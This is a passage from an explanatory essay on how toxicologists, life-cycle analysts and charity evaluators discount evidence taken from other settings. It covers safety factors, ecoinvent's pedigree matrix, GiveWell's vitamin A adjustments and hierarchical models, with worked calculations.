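A toxicologist with data on one of the four parts replaces that part and keeps the other three. For example, Martin and colleagues report that when the liver enzyme CYP1A2 breaks down a substance, rats clear it an average of 6.2 times as fast as people do. For a chemical with that ratio, the total factor would be 6.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 155, and the human limit would fall by about a third. Data can also raise the limit. When a substance accumulates in the body, assessors can compare the amounts inside animals and people instead of the doses they swallow, then drop the 4.0, which leaves a factor of 25.

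*Derivation of a no-significant-risk-level for tetrabromobisphenol A* (2018) uses the same logic to set a limit for a flame retardant. It starts from a human-equivalent dose of 25.6 milligrams per kilogram per day, which already allows for toxicokinetic differences between species. It then divides this dose by 10 for differences among people, 3 for toxicodynamic differences between species and another 3 for limitations of the studies. Each 3 stands for the square root of 10, so the combined factor is 100 rather than 90, and the limit is 0.26 milligrams per kilogram per day.

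Renwick chose parts that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" He admitted that the data would have justified a factor of 10 for toxicokinetic differences between species alone. The split made it easier to use new measurements, but it did not show that the total of 100 was right.

### How often ten is enough

For 61 cancer drugs, researchers compared the dose that killed 10 percent of animals with the highest dose patients could tolerate. The animal dose was more than ten times the human dose for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the studies were short, patients with advanced cancer may be unusually sensitive, and a lethal dose is very different from a dose with no effect. Martin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 58 compounds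 that used better measures of toxicity. It estimated that a factor of 10 is large enough to extrapolate to people for 49 percent of chemicals tested in mice and 71 percent of those tested in rats.

Body size explains much of the difference between species. Small animals use more energy per kilogram and tend to clear chemicals faster, so scaling a dose to humans by energy use means dividing it by 7 for a mouse, 4 for a rat and 1.4 for a dog. A fixed factor of 10 covers this correction and leaves a further margin of about 7 for a dog study but only 1.4 for a mouse study. The European Chemicals Agency instead multiplies each scaling factor by 2.5, which gives 17.5 for mice, 10 for rats and 3.5 for dogs.

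Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* that uncertainty factors tend to be conservative. Martin and colleagues argue that toxicologists intended the factor of 100 to be adequate, not to cover the worst case. The data on mice support Martin and colleagues, at least for the species factor. Whether 100 protects people well enough also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which regulators have never defined in law. A common proposal is one extra case per 100,000 people, far too few for an animal test to detect. Bennekou and colleagues kept the factor of 100 in October 2026 but asked for an international group to examine its basis.

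A smaller factor has better evidence behind it. Assessors use it when they have only a 90-day animal study and need to protect people for life. In 289 pesticide evaluations, the harmless dose in rats was on average 2.5 times as high in the shorter studies as in the long ones. But rats eat less per kilogram as they grow, so the same concentration in their feed gives them a lower average dose over a long study. That accounts for a factor of 1.7, leaving about 1.5 for any real effect of longer exposure. Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2, provided the shorter study measured the relevant effects.

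### What happens when cautious factors multiply

*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) describes the five factors that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses. They cover differences between species, differences between people, short studies, missing studies, and cases where even the lowest dose tested caused harm. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. In 2002 a technical panel at the agency recommended a ceiling of 3,000, and advised against setting any safe dose when four or more areas needed the full factor of 10. The ceiling prevents absurdly small limits, but once it is reached, further gaps in the evidence stop affecting the result, much as they do when a reliability score reaches its floor of zero.

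Whether multiplying factors makes a limit too cautious depends on how cautious each factor is. If each factor is large enough for 95 percent of chemicals, and the differences the factors cover are independent, equally variable and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the product of two factors is large enough for 99 percent of chemicals and the product of three for 99.8 percent, because few chemicals are extreme in every respect. But if each factor is large enough for only half of chemicals, the product of any number of them is also large enough for only half. The mouse data suggest that the species factor may be large enough for only about half of chemicals.

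*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) replaces each fixed factor with a distribution. Users of the method must first decide how large an effect matters, what share of the population may experience it and how confident they want to be. For example, they might look for the dose at which, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 1 percent of people would have their body weight change by more than 10 percent. Dividing by a fixed factor of 100 requires none of these decisions, so the resulting limit doesn't show how much risk remains at that dose or how quickly the risk rises at higher doses.

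*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) applies this approach, using ranges as inputs, to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical that affected the testes of test animals.

| Input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Animal dose (mg per kg per day) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Factor for body size | 8.02 | 15.21 |
| Factor for other species differences | 0.33 | 3 |
| Factor for differences among people | 2.24 | 41.88 |

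The low end of 0.33 allows for people being less sensitive than the animals. Taking the most cautious end of every range gives 0.20 / (15.21 × 3 × 41.88), or about 0.0001 milligrams. Combining the ranges as distributions gives a limit of 0.0005 milligrams, five times as high. If the inputs are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and each range covers 90 percent of the possibilities, choosing every cautious end raises the confidence from 95 to about 99.8 percent.

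The paper's limit from conventional fixed factors is 0.001, twice the probabilistic one. Fixed factors were therefore less cautious for this chemical, although multiplying worst cases would have been much more cautious. Differences among people account for more than half of the combined uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, so research on those differences would help most, and another study in rats would do little to narrow the uncertainty.

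### The pedigree matrix

Life-cycle assessment adds up the materials, energy and emissions involved in a product from extraction to disposal. Analysts rarely have measurements for every step, so they borrow figures from other settings. The guideline for ecoinvent, a widely used database, gives the example of using data on South African electricity for an activity in Nigeria.

Funtowicz and Ravetz introduced the *pedigree matrix* in 1990 to turn descriptions of data quality into numbers. Weidema and Wesnæs adapted it for life-cycle assessment in 1996. Analysts score each figure from 1 (best) to 5 on the reliability of its source, the completeness of the sample, and its match in time, geography and technology. The table shows the criteria for the three kinds of match and, in brackets, the variance that ecoinvent adds for each score.

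| Score | Time | Geography | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 3 years apart (0) | Area under study (0) | Same firms, process and materials (0) |
| 2 | Less than 6 years (0.0002) | Larger area that includes it (0.000025) | Same technology, other firms (0.0006) |
| 3 | Less than 10 years (0.002) | Similar production conditions (0.0001) | Same process, different technology (0.008) |
| 4 | Less than 15 years (0.008) | Slightly similar conditions (0.0006) | Related process or material (0.04) |
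| 5 | Older or unknown (0.04) | Very different or unknown (0.002) | Related process in a laboratory or with different technology (0.12) |

These variances apply to the logarithm of the figure, and the formula adds them up:

total variance = basic variance + reliability + completeness + time + geography + technology

The basic variance covers the uncertainty that would remain with perfectly matched data. The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, and raising *e* to that power gives the *geometric standard deviation*, or GSD. The 95 percent range runs from the estimate divided by GSD² to the estimate multiplied by GSD².

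Suppose an analyst needs to know how much electricity a new Moroccan factory uses to make a batch of packaging. The only figure available, 100 kilowatt-hours, comes from reliable measurements taken 12 years ago at French factories with older machines. The analyst scores the match as 4 for time, 4 for geography and 3 for technology, which adds 0.008, 0.0006 and 0.008 to the basic variance for electricity of 0.0006. The total variance is 0.0172, which gives a geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 1.14. Dividing and multiplying 100 by the square of the GSD, 1.30, gives a range of 77 to 130 kilowatt-hours. With a perfect match, the central estimate would still be 100, but the range would be 95 to 105.

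### Checking the expert factors against data

The organisation behind the database commissioned a study to replace the experts' numbers with measured ones. In *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, Ciroth (2012) started with data that closely matched a chosen target, then gradually relaxed one criterion. To test the effect of age, for example, he measured the spread of vehicle emissions in 2010, then from 2005 to 2010, and so on back to 1990. He divided the GSD of each wider group by the GSD of the best-matched group and used the ratio as the new factor.

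The next table gives the expert and measured factors, in that order, with the expert variances converted to GSDs.

| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.02 / 1.54 | 1.05 / 1.61 | 1.09 / 1.69 | 1.22 / none |
| Completeness | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.04 | 1.05 / 1.08 | 1.09 / none |
| Time | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.05 / 1.10 | 1.09 / 1.19 | 1.22 / 1.29 |
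| Geography | 1.01 / 1.04 | 1.01 / 1.08 | 1.02 / 1.11 | 1.05 / none |
| Technology | 1.02 / 1.18 | 1.09 / 1.65 | 1.22 / 2.08 | 1.41 / 2.80 |

Every measured factor is larger than the one the experts estimated. The experts came fairly close on the oldest data but badly underestimated the effect of a different technology. With the measured factors, the range for the Moroccan factory widens from 77–130 to 34–295 kilowatt-hours, almost entirely because of the older machines.

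Ciroth concluded more mildly that the new factors were "not so different" from the old ones, except for reliability and technology. But he seems to have compared numbers on different scales, since the database's earlier factors were contributions to GSD² and his were plain GSDs. For completeness scores of 2 to 4, the squared expert factors are 1.02, 1.05 and 1.09, which look close to his 1.03, 1.04 and 1.08. Without squaring, the expert factors are only 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05.

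A similar confusion may have affected software. In April 2026 openLCA, which distributes a version of the database for its own software, replaced the pedigree factors with their square roots, the same step that converts GSD² to GSD. The update also added pedigree uncertainty to figures that had carried only basic uncertainty, so earlier simulations using those figures had made no allowance for data from the wrong place or time.

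The measured factors are rough. Most of the data came from transport, and the technology factors came from passenger cars. The completeness factors came from weighing yoghurt cups in Berlin supermarkets. For geography at score 3, three sources gave factors of about 1.03, 1.08 and 1.48, and Ciroth chose the middle one. One database implied a factor of 43.6 for the least reliable data, but he rejected this as probably too high. The factors therefore still depend partly on expert judgement, though readers can see where he used it.

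A single factor for age also hides large differences between substances. Over 20 years the factor was 1.01 for carbon dioxide from vehicles but 3.86 for sulphur dioxide, which governments had regulated during that period. Some of the apparent effect of age is also due to technology, because newer cars have different engines and fuels. An analyst who adds both variances may therefore count the same change twice.

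Another problem has the opposite effect, so the measured factors may still be too small when even the best-matched data vary a lot. The formula adds variances, but dividing one GSD by another subtracts standard deviations on the logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation on that scale grows from 0.5 to 0.7, the extra variance is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, but the ratio method squares the difference of 0.2 and gives only 0.04.

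Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013) present the new numbers in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent* as candidates that further analysis could change. The 2013 ecoinvent guideline kept the expert variances but noted that those for reliability and technology might be too low. The evidence that the technology variance is too low seems strong, but the size of the error is much less certain outside transport.

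### Shifting an estimate or widening its range

When evidence is a poor match, a toxicologist lowers the human limit, whereas a life-cycle analyst leaves the estimate alone and widens the range around it. The toxicologist's limit is meant to protect people rather than to be a best guess at the dose that harms them. Lowering it makes sense when setting it too high is much worse than setting it too low. For example, manufacturers must use less of a food additive or find a substitute if its limit is too low, but people may fall ill if the limit is too high.

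The distinction matters when people reuse the limits for other purposes. If two chemicals are equally toxic, but one has thorough studies and a factor of 100 while the other has gaps in its evidence and a factor of 1,000, the second gets a limit ten times lower. The lower limit gives the second chemical's manufacturer a good reason to fund better studies, but it would mislead a company trying to choose the less toxic chemical, because the limits differ only in the quality of the research behind them.

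Life-cycle analysts usually compare products, so they have no safe direction in which to adjust an estimate. Raising the estimated emissions of a badly documented product would favour its rival, and lowering them would favour the product itself. Widening the range shows the uncertainty without favouring either product. It can still raise the mean, because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. With the measured factors, the Moroccan factory's central estimate stays at 100 kilowatt-hours, but the mean is about 116.

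Widening the range is also a poor substitute for correcting the estimate when the direction of the difference is known. Leaded petrol disappeared from the European market during the period Ciroth studied, so an old figure for lead emissions is almost certainly too high for a modern car. Widening the range equally in both directions to allow for the figure's age would give higher emissions as much weight as lower ones. An analyst should lower the estimate instead, as toxicologists do when they scale a dose for body size.

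The second city's decision about tutoring is more like comparing products than setting a safe dose. Overestimating or underestimating the gain could lead to a bad decision, so dividing the gain of 0.30 by a safety factor would not make the decision safer. The city could widen the range instead. If its tutors used a different method, the measured factor of 1.65 for technology would give a range of 0.11 to 0.82, before any allowance for sampling error. But that factor was measured for car emissions, and neither a single multiplier nor a range built from multipliers can include the possibility that tutoring does harm.

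## Percentage discounts on effect sizes in charity evaluation

Charity evaluators discount the size of the effect itself. To predict what a programme will achieve in a new place, they multiply a trial's result by one number for internal validity and another for external validity:

predicted effect = trial effect × internal multiplier × external multiplier

GiveWell is a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors by estimating how much good each does per dollar. In its *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis*, the external multiplier covers differences in how staff deliver a treatment as well as in the people treated. GiveWell needs a best guess rather than a safe limit, because donors who give to one programme have less to give to another.

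### The Founders Pledge guide

*Replicability and Generalisability* explains how Founders Pledge, another group of charity researchers, chooses the two numbers. The main reason for an internal discount is that small trials tend to overestimate effects. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and a trial's standard error is 0.25. The trial will find a statistically significant effect only about 13 percent of the time, and when it does, its estimate will average about three times the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these inflated estimates.

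Founders Pledge expects the typical trial it uses to need an internal multiplier of 0.5 to 0.6. It calls this an adjustment of "50-60%", which is easy to misread, because a 60 percent adjustment reduces the effect by 40 percent. The tutoring trial would need much less correction because its standard error is only 0.05, so a trial of that size would almost always detect even a true gain of 0.20.

To assess external validity, Founders Pledge follows the economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee in asking four questions. Researchers first list the conditions the programme needs and ask whether they hold in the new place. A radio campaign about contraception, for instance, needs listeners, a supply of contraceptives and women who want them but don't use them. Researchers then ask whether people in the trial behaved differently because they knew someone was watching, as people may wash their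 hands more often in front of an observer. Third, they ask whether the programme would have effects that appear only at scale, such as cash payments raising local prices. Finally, they ask whether staff will deliver the programme less carefully once it spreads beyond the trial.

In the guide's worked example, a radio campaign in a trial raised the share of women using modern contraception by 5.9 percentage points. The researcher chose a percentage for each concern and divided this effect by one plus that percentage.

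| Multiplier | Concern | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Exaggeration from limited sample size | 1.06 |
| Internal | Biased answers or analysis | 1.15 |
| External | Women in the trial lived unusually close to health centres | 1.20 |
| External | Broadcasts may suit local culture less well as the campaign spreads | 1.20 |
| External | Effects of scale | 1.05 |

The internal multiplier is 1 / (1.06 × 1.15) = 0.82, and the external one is 1 / (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.05) = 0.66. The predicted effect is 5.9 × 0.82 × 0.66, or about 3.2 percentage points. Observation effects have no separate row because the researcher already counted them under biased answers.

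The researcher describes the two largest external adjustments as discounts of 20 percent, but dividing by 1.2 removes only 17 percent. Division is correct for a trial that overstated its effect by 20 percent, because the reported figure is then 1.2 times the true one. Someone who expects the campaign to work 20 percent less well in the new country should multiply by 0.8 instead. Applying all three external discounts this way gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.61, which lowers the prediction to 2.9 points. An earlier version of the guide added the percentages together, until a reader pointed out that independent effects should be multiplied.

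The percentages are mostly judgements. The researcher first set the allowance for bias at 10 percent, then raised it to 15 percent after comparing the result with how much other published effects had shrunk in replications. Scale could have increased or reduced the effect, since women who missed the broadcasts might have heard about contraception from those who listened. Founders Pledge, citing the economist Eva Vivalt, also warns that an effect may reverse in a new setting, but none of the multipliers in the example allows for this.

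### Whether the procedure beats halving every effect

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the guide. The first, who was anonymous, praised it for raising important points in simple language but thought its instructions were too imprecise to use yet. This evaluator would have presented the guide as a research note and could not tell whether the method would work for several studies at once.

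The second evaluator, Max Maier, found the steps plausible and expected them to be much better than using unadjusted results. But he was unsure whether they would do better than a simpler rule, such as dividing every effect by two. The radio example gives his doubt some support. Its two multipliers combine to 0.54, so five separate judgements led to a prediction of 3.2 points, compared with 2.95 from halving. The procedure could still be more accurate across many programmes if it correctly identified which effects would shrink most. Testing this would require applying both rules to a set of old trials and comparing the predictions with later results from the new settings.

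Maier also saw serious potential problems in how the guide treats uncertainty. The tutoring example shows one of them. Suppose an official divides the effect by 1.05 for possible exaggeration, by 1.2 because pupils in the second city already have free after-school lessons, and by 1.2 again because its tutors have less experience. The combined multiplier is 0.66, and the expected gain falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If the official also multiplies the whole interval by 0.66, it shrinks from 0.20–0.40 to 0.13–0.26. The official would then appear to know the effect in the second city more precisely than the researchers knew it in the first. A sound calculation would treat each multiplier as uncertain, which would widen the interval.

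Founders Pledge recommends replacing guesses with data where possible. For example, if a vitamin supplement helps only people who lack the vitamin, researchers can use the new place's deficiency rate in their calculations.

### Vitamin A from the 1980s to today

GiveWell discounts the trial results for vitamin A capsules, which help children resist infection. According to GiveWell's podcast episode *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* (2026), eleven large trials, most of them run in the 1980s and 1990s, found that the capsules reduced deaths among young children by 19 percent on average. For the places it models today, GiveWell estimates a reduction of between 1 and 11 percent, with a median of 4 percent. The median estimate is therefore about 79 percent lower than the trial average, and the discounts range from about 42 to 95 percent.

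The evaluators had several separate reasons to adjust the trials' result.

| Reason | Type of validity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Less vitamin A deficiency | External | 0.47 (Guinea, 2024) |
| Fewer deaths from measles and diarrhoea | External | 0.48 (Guinea, 2024) |
| Capsules every six months instead of five | External | 0.83 |
| Overlap with azithromycin, an antibiotic that other programmes give to children | External | About 0.85 |
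| Possible unpublished trials | Internal | None, after investigation |

The figures for Guinea come from GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024), and the azithromycin figure comes from GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a December 2025 review of its own past errors. The 2024 calculation started with an older estimate from a Cochrane review of 19 trials, which found a 24 percent reduction in deaths. About 87 percent of children in the trials received the capsules, so GiveWell divided 24 by 0.87 to get a 27 percent reduction among children who received them. It then multiplied by 0.75 for internal validity and 0.29 for external validity, which left a reduction of about 6 percent.

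The 0.29 has two main parts. The first adjusts for vitamin A deficiency, which affected an estimated 59 percent of children in the trials and 28 percent in Guinea. If the benefit is proportional to the rate of deficiency, the multiplier is 28/59 = 0.47. The second adjusts for causes of death. Measles and diarrhoea, the diseases vitamin A seems to act on most, caused a 65 percent smaller share of child deaths in Guinea than in the trials, while the share from all infectious diseases was 2 percent larger. GiveWell gave these changes weights of 80 and 20 percent, so the multiplier is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.02 = 0.48.

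Multiplying 0.47 by 0.48 gives about 0.23, but GiveWell raised this by a quarter, to 0.29. It reasoned that deficiency and disease tend to decline together, so multiplying in full would risk "double penalizing" the programme. This correction makes sense only if the two figures partly measure the same difference. Even if deficiency and disease decline together, they may each affect the benefit separately, and then the estimate for a country with less of both should get both reductions in full. GiveWell considers the size of the correction highly uncertain.

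GiveWell's 17 percent cut for timing can be explained by how long a dose lasts in the body, which is about four months. The trials gave a dose every five months on average, so children were protected for about four months in every five, compared with four in every six in today's programmes. The second share is 0.83 times the first, a reduction of 17 percent.

The statistical evidence on timing is weaker. In GiveWell's early analysis, trials with more frequent doses tended to show larger benefits, but chance could easily have produced the pattern (p = 0.17). GiveWell has since worked on the question with a statistician and is now more confident in the relationship. But Mozaffarian's *Mortality Benefits of Vitamin A Are Not Affected by Varying Frequency* analysed 17 trials with 1.18 million children and reached the opposite conclusion. The cut is reasonable, but it rests more on how long a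 dose lasts than on differences between the trials' results.

If researchers left disappointing results unpublished, the published average would be too high even for the places and years they studied. Meager and Więcek found statistical signs of strong publication bias, and correcting for it halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by keeping only the eleven large trials designed to measure deaths. Such trials would have been hard to hide, and GiveWell also asked two veteran vitamin A researchers, Keith West and Reynaldo Martorell, whether they knew of any that had gone unpublished. Both were confident that there were none, so GiveWell dropped the adjustment.

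Looking for the missing trials was better than choosing a percentage, but it depends on the memories of people close to the research, including West, who ran some of the trials. The new starting figure of 19 percent is close to the 18 percent left after applying the internal discount of 25 percent to the old figure of 24 percent. External validity is therefore the main reason GiveWell now predicts a much smaller effect than the trials found.

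### The trial that should have worked

The largest vitamin A trial, DEVTA, gives reason to doubt the external adjustment. It covered about a million children in Uttar Pradesh, India, between 1999 and 2004, and found that vitamin A reduced deaths by only 4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from an 11 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. When analysts assume that vitamin A has the same effect everywhere, DEVTA receives over 60 percent of the weight in the Cochrane review, and the combined reduction is 12 percent. When they allow the effect to vary, DEVTA's weight falls to about 14 percent, and the average reduction rises to 24 percent.

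One explanation is that many children in DEVTA never received the capsules. Reported coverage was 86 percent, but children's centres delivered the capsules, and a survey soon afterwards found that only 19 percent of young children in the state had used any service at such a centre in the previous year. GiveWell believes the true coverage was lower than reported. But coverage would have had to be below 20 percent to explain the whole gap between DEVTA and the earlier trials, and GiveWell considers that unlikely.

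The factors in GiveWell's external adjustment don't explain the result either. About 65 percent of the children tested in DEVTA's control group were deficient, slightly more than the average of 59 percent across the trials. Measles and diarrhoea caused about 28 percent of child deaths in India at the time, compared with an average of 34 percent. Using these figures in the method applied to Guinea, and assuming that other infections were equally common, gives a multiplier of about 0.95. The method would therefore have predicted a reduction in child deaths of about 23 percent, but DEVTA found a reduction of 4 percent.

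In the podcast, GiveWell notes that its estimates for today's programmes, with a median of 4 percent, are close to DEVTA's result. This similarity is less reassuring than it seems, because GiveWell predicts small effects today based on declines in deficiency and disease, while DEVTA found a small effect where deficiency was still common.

A broader test in 2023 had a similar result. GiveWell used deficiency and disease rates to predict the effect in each of 18 trials, and found no relationship between the predictions and the actual results. It called this concerning and said it was less confident that the adjustment captures why results differ. However, many of the deficiency and disease figures were rough estimates, and errors in them could hide a real relationship. Vitamin A still very likely does less for children who already have enough of it, so the direction of GiveWell's discount has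 good biological support, but the trials provide little evidence for its size.

An evaluator needs to know how deficiency affects the benefit and also how common deficiency is, which can be hard to measure. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found that 54 percent of young children were deficient according to one blood marker and 1.2 percent according to another. Under GiveWell's assumption that the benefit is proportional to deficiency, the first figure gives a multiplier of 0.92 and the second gives 0.02. GiveWell consulted several experts, none of whom had a clear answer, and combined the two markers into an estimate of about 14 percent.

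That estimate is also hard to compare with the trials, because the trials that measured deficiency directly all used the older marker, the level of retinol in the blood. If the newer marker lowers the estimate for Nigeria but nobody similarly corrects the trials' 59 percent, the ratio of the Nigerian estimate to the trials' figure will be too low. GiveWell is now funding research on how to interpret the markers.

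GiveWell also considers this uncertainty when deciding which places to fund. Its *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025) explains a $23.6 million grant to the charity that supports the capsule campaigns. GiveWell normally requires a programme to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. It estimated only 6.9 times for Burkina Faso but funded the programme there anyway, partly because a recent survey had found high deficiency on both markers. Its estimate for the grant as a whole was 25 times, despite the heavy discount, because the capsules are so cheap.

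A new trial would measure today's effect directly, but it would need to be very large because child deaths are now rarer and the expected benefit is smaller. According to GiveWell, a trial with fewer than a million children would be large enough in only a few places. Researchers also couldn't ethically create a control group by withdrawing capsules from children who already receive them.

### When the adjustment raises the estimate

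Iron-fortified flour shows why an evaluator should not assume that an external multiplier will be below 1. In *Understanding the gaps between academia and policymaking*, Brown describes how GiveWell assessed Fortify Health, a charity that helps Indian millers add iron to wheat flour. The evidence came from a meta-analysis of 18 trials, whose participants consumed an average of 1,903 extra milligrams of iron a year. GiveWell estimated that people eating Fortify Health's flour would consume 67 percent as much extra iron.

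Adjusting only for the amount of iron would have cut the expected effect by a third, but iron improves health only if the body absorbs it, and absorption depends on the compound that carries it. Fortify Health uses sodium iron EDTA, which the body absorbs about 2.3 times as well as ferrous sulphate, one of the compounds used in the trials. After adjusting for all the trials' compounds, Brown and colleagues estimated that people eating the charity's flour would absorb 167 percent as much iron as the trial participants. This raised the multiplier for the amount of iron from 0.67 to 1.67.

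GiveWell made no adjustment for two other differences, tea drinking and initial iron levels. Tea reduces iron absorption, and people who have less iron to begin with may absorb more, but GiveWell had no information on either group's diet or on the iron levels of Fortify Health's customers. Leaving out a factor is the same as giving it a multiplier of 1. That was probably better here than inventing a discount, since tea and low iron levels could push the estimate in opposite directions.

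Brown recommends writing down each step by which a programme is supposed to work and asking how the new setting might interrupt it. This doesn't always lead to a calculation. For example, cash payments in one village can raise prices in the next, making people there poorer. The size of this effect depends on how easily traders move goods between markets and on where people live, but the cash charity GiveDirectly had not recorded where households in the untreated villages were. Some studies found harm to neighbours, some found none and some found a benefit. GiveWell settled on a 5 percent discount, which Brown describes as more subjective than GiveWell would have liked.

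### How far evaluators differ

Evaluators who start with the same trials can choose different multipliers. SoGive's *Vitamin A Supplementation Intervention Report* also starts with a 24 percent reduction in deaths, but keeps 85 percent of it after adjusting for internal validity, whereas GiveWell kept 75 percent in 2024.

GiveWell's spreadsheet *Setting the VAS internal validity (IV) adjustment* shows how an analyst arrived at a discount for vitamin A supplementation. The analyst gave half the weight to the trial results at face value, a multiplier of 1.00, and half to a multiplier of 0.64, based on a calculation of how many deaths vitamin A could plausibly prevent through measles and diarrhoea. The average is 0.82, and a further deduction of 7.5 percentage points for the quality of old trials reduces it to about 0.74. The analyst also compared the programme with other health programmes,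 which gave a multiplier of 0.61, but assigned this no weight. Weighting all three equally, with the same deduction, would have produced about 0.68. The spreadsheet makes the reasoning easy to check, but another analyst could reasonably have chosen different weights.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) compares whole evaluations instead of single adjustments. Coefficient Giving makes its own grants and also funds many of GiveWell's recommendations, so it needs to convert between the two organisations' estimates. In 2022 each organisation assessed a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's cost-effectiveness estimates were 18 percent higher than GiveWell's for the same grants, so it used a conversion factor of 1.18.

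A 2025 comparison found that the two organisations disagreed much more than in 2022, but only about Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include riskier work on policy and research. Coefficient Giving's estimates for these grants were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in 2022. For GiveWell's grants, they were 1.11 times as high, almost the same as before. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides' views and raised the conversion factor to 1.6. Different researchers had assessed different grants in the two years, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that either organisation changed its methods.

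Coefficient Giving and GiveWell closely agree on GiveWell's grants but reach their totals differently. Coefficient Giving reports that GiveWell makes more downward adjustments, including for external validity, but counts more secondary benefits, such as higher incomes for people who were healthier as children. These differences largely cancel out, so two evaluators can reach similar estimates of how good a charity is even if they disagree about how much of a trial's effect will carry over to a new setting.

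### Predictions compared with results

GiveWell has begun reviewing its past grants in what it calls lookbacks. In May 2025 it published one on vitamin A in Nigeria, and its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (June 2026) describes four more.

| Programme | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,000 deaths averted | About 450 |
| Cash for parents who vaccinate their children, Nigeria | 4,000 deaths averted | About 8,000 |
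| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people using them | About a sixth |
| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 25 percent fall in child deaths | Very close to that |
| Help with supplying a pneumonia drug, Tanzania | More clinics with the drug in stock | Broadly as expected |

The vitamin A programme reached about as many children as planned, but GiveWell lowered its estimate of the grant's value, mainly because it revised two assumptions. It had assumed that 25 percent of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, but now puts the figure at 14 percent, and at 10 to 18 percent in the states the grant supported. It had also assumed that only 5 percent of children would have received capsules without the charity, and now believes about 45 percent would have. Replacing the 2021 external-validity adjustment with the current one, which also reflects newer figures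 on measles and diarrhoea, reduces the grant's estimated value by about 60 percent.

The external multiplier fell by more than half in about three years, although no new trial had changed the evidence on vitamin A itself. That is a large error for a discount meant to account for the setting. The revised figure could also be wrong, because nobody counted the deaths the programme prevented. The lookback compares an old model with a newer one and relies on the same disputed Nigerian survey.

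The second error, about children who would have received capsules anyway, also has a parallel in malaria net campaigns. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes how staff looking for flaws in its research questioned the assumption that only 5 percent of people would get nets without a free distribution campaign. That figure was in line with trials from about 30 years earlier. After checking recent surveys, GiveWell raised it to between 23 and 29 percent of young children in four African countries, which reduced the campaigns' estimated value by 20 to 25 percent. The nets may protect each child as well as before, but a campaign adds less when more children would have nets without it, just as tutoring can add less in the second city because children there already have free after-school lessons.

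The errors on vaccination and water had little to do with how well a treatment works in a new place. The vaccination programme cost about half the expected $40 per child, partly because Nigeria's currency lost value and the charity became more efficient as it grew. The chlorine dispensers were in place, but far fewer people used them than the charity's monitoring had suggested. GiveWell attributes most of that discrepancy to staff not following the written procedure for choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. Discounting the trials' effect would have made the vaccination error worse and could have corrected the water estimate only by luck.

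In Tanzania, the share of clinics with the pneumonia drug amoxicillin in stock rose from about 50 to 90 percent. Supplies of other medicines also rose, but more slowly, which suggests that the programme helped. It is still hard to know what the government would have done without the programme, and the comparison measures the drug's supply, not its effect on patients.

The malaria review is the only one of the five that compares a prediction about deaths with deaths in the target setting. Net campaigns reached different Congolese provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. The fall in mortality was close to the predicted 25 percent. This suggests that decades-old net trials can still guide decisions if evaluators adjust the results for current conditions. But the comparison covers one programme in one country, and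 nets are supported by an unusually strong set of trials. It doesn't show that similar adjustments work for vitamin A, where GiveWell's predictions did not match the results of the original trials.

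## Statistical methods that reduce the weight of outside data

Statisticians can calculate a discount instead of choosing one if they know roughly how much true effects vary from place to place. They usually use a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that tutoring has its own true effect in each city and that these effects vary around a common mean, μ, with a standard deviation of τ. If τ is zero, tutoring works equally well everywhere, and a trial in one city needs no discount when applied to another. If τ is large, the trial is a poor guide to other cities.

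The true effects in the two cities are

θ₁ = μ + d₁

θ₂ = μ + d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are independent deviations from the mean, each with a variance of τ². The difference between the cities is d₂ − d₁, which has a variance of 2τ² because both cities deviate. The trial measured θ₁ with an error variance of 0.05². An official with no prior view of μ therefore expects a gain of 0.30 in the second city, with a variance of

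0.05² + 2τ²

For example, if τ is 0.10, the variance is 0.0225 and the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The estimate stays at 0.30, but its 95 percent interval widens from 0.20–0.40 to 0.01–0.59.

Under this model, running trials in more cities would help more than enlarging the trial in the first city. Enrolling every pupil in the first city could remove only the 0.05² term, which would lower the standard error from 0.15 to 0.14. Trials of the same size in five cities would lower it to 0.11, because they would estimate the common mean more precisely. With *k* trials, the variance for a new city is τ² + (τ² + 0.05²)/*k*, so even a hundred trials elsewhere could not bring the standard error below 0.10.

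All this assumes that the effects in the two cities are *exchangeable*, meaning that the official has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in the other. The second city's free after-school lessons break this assumption, so the official would first need to lower the estimate to account for the lessons, then use τ only for the remaining unexplained differences.

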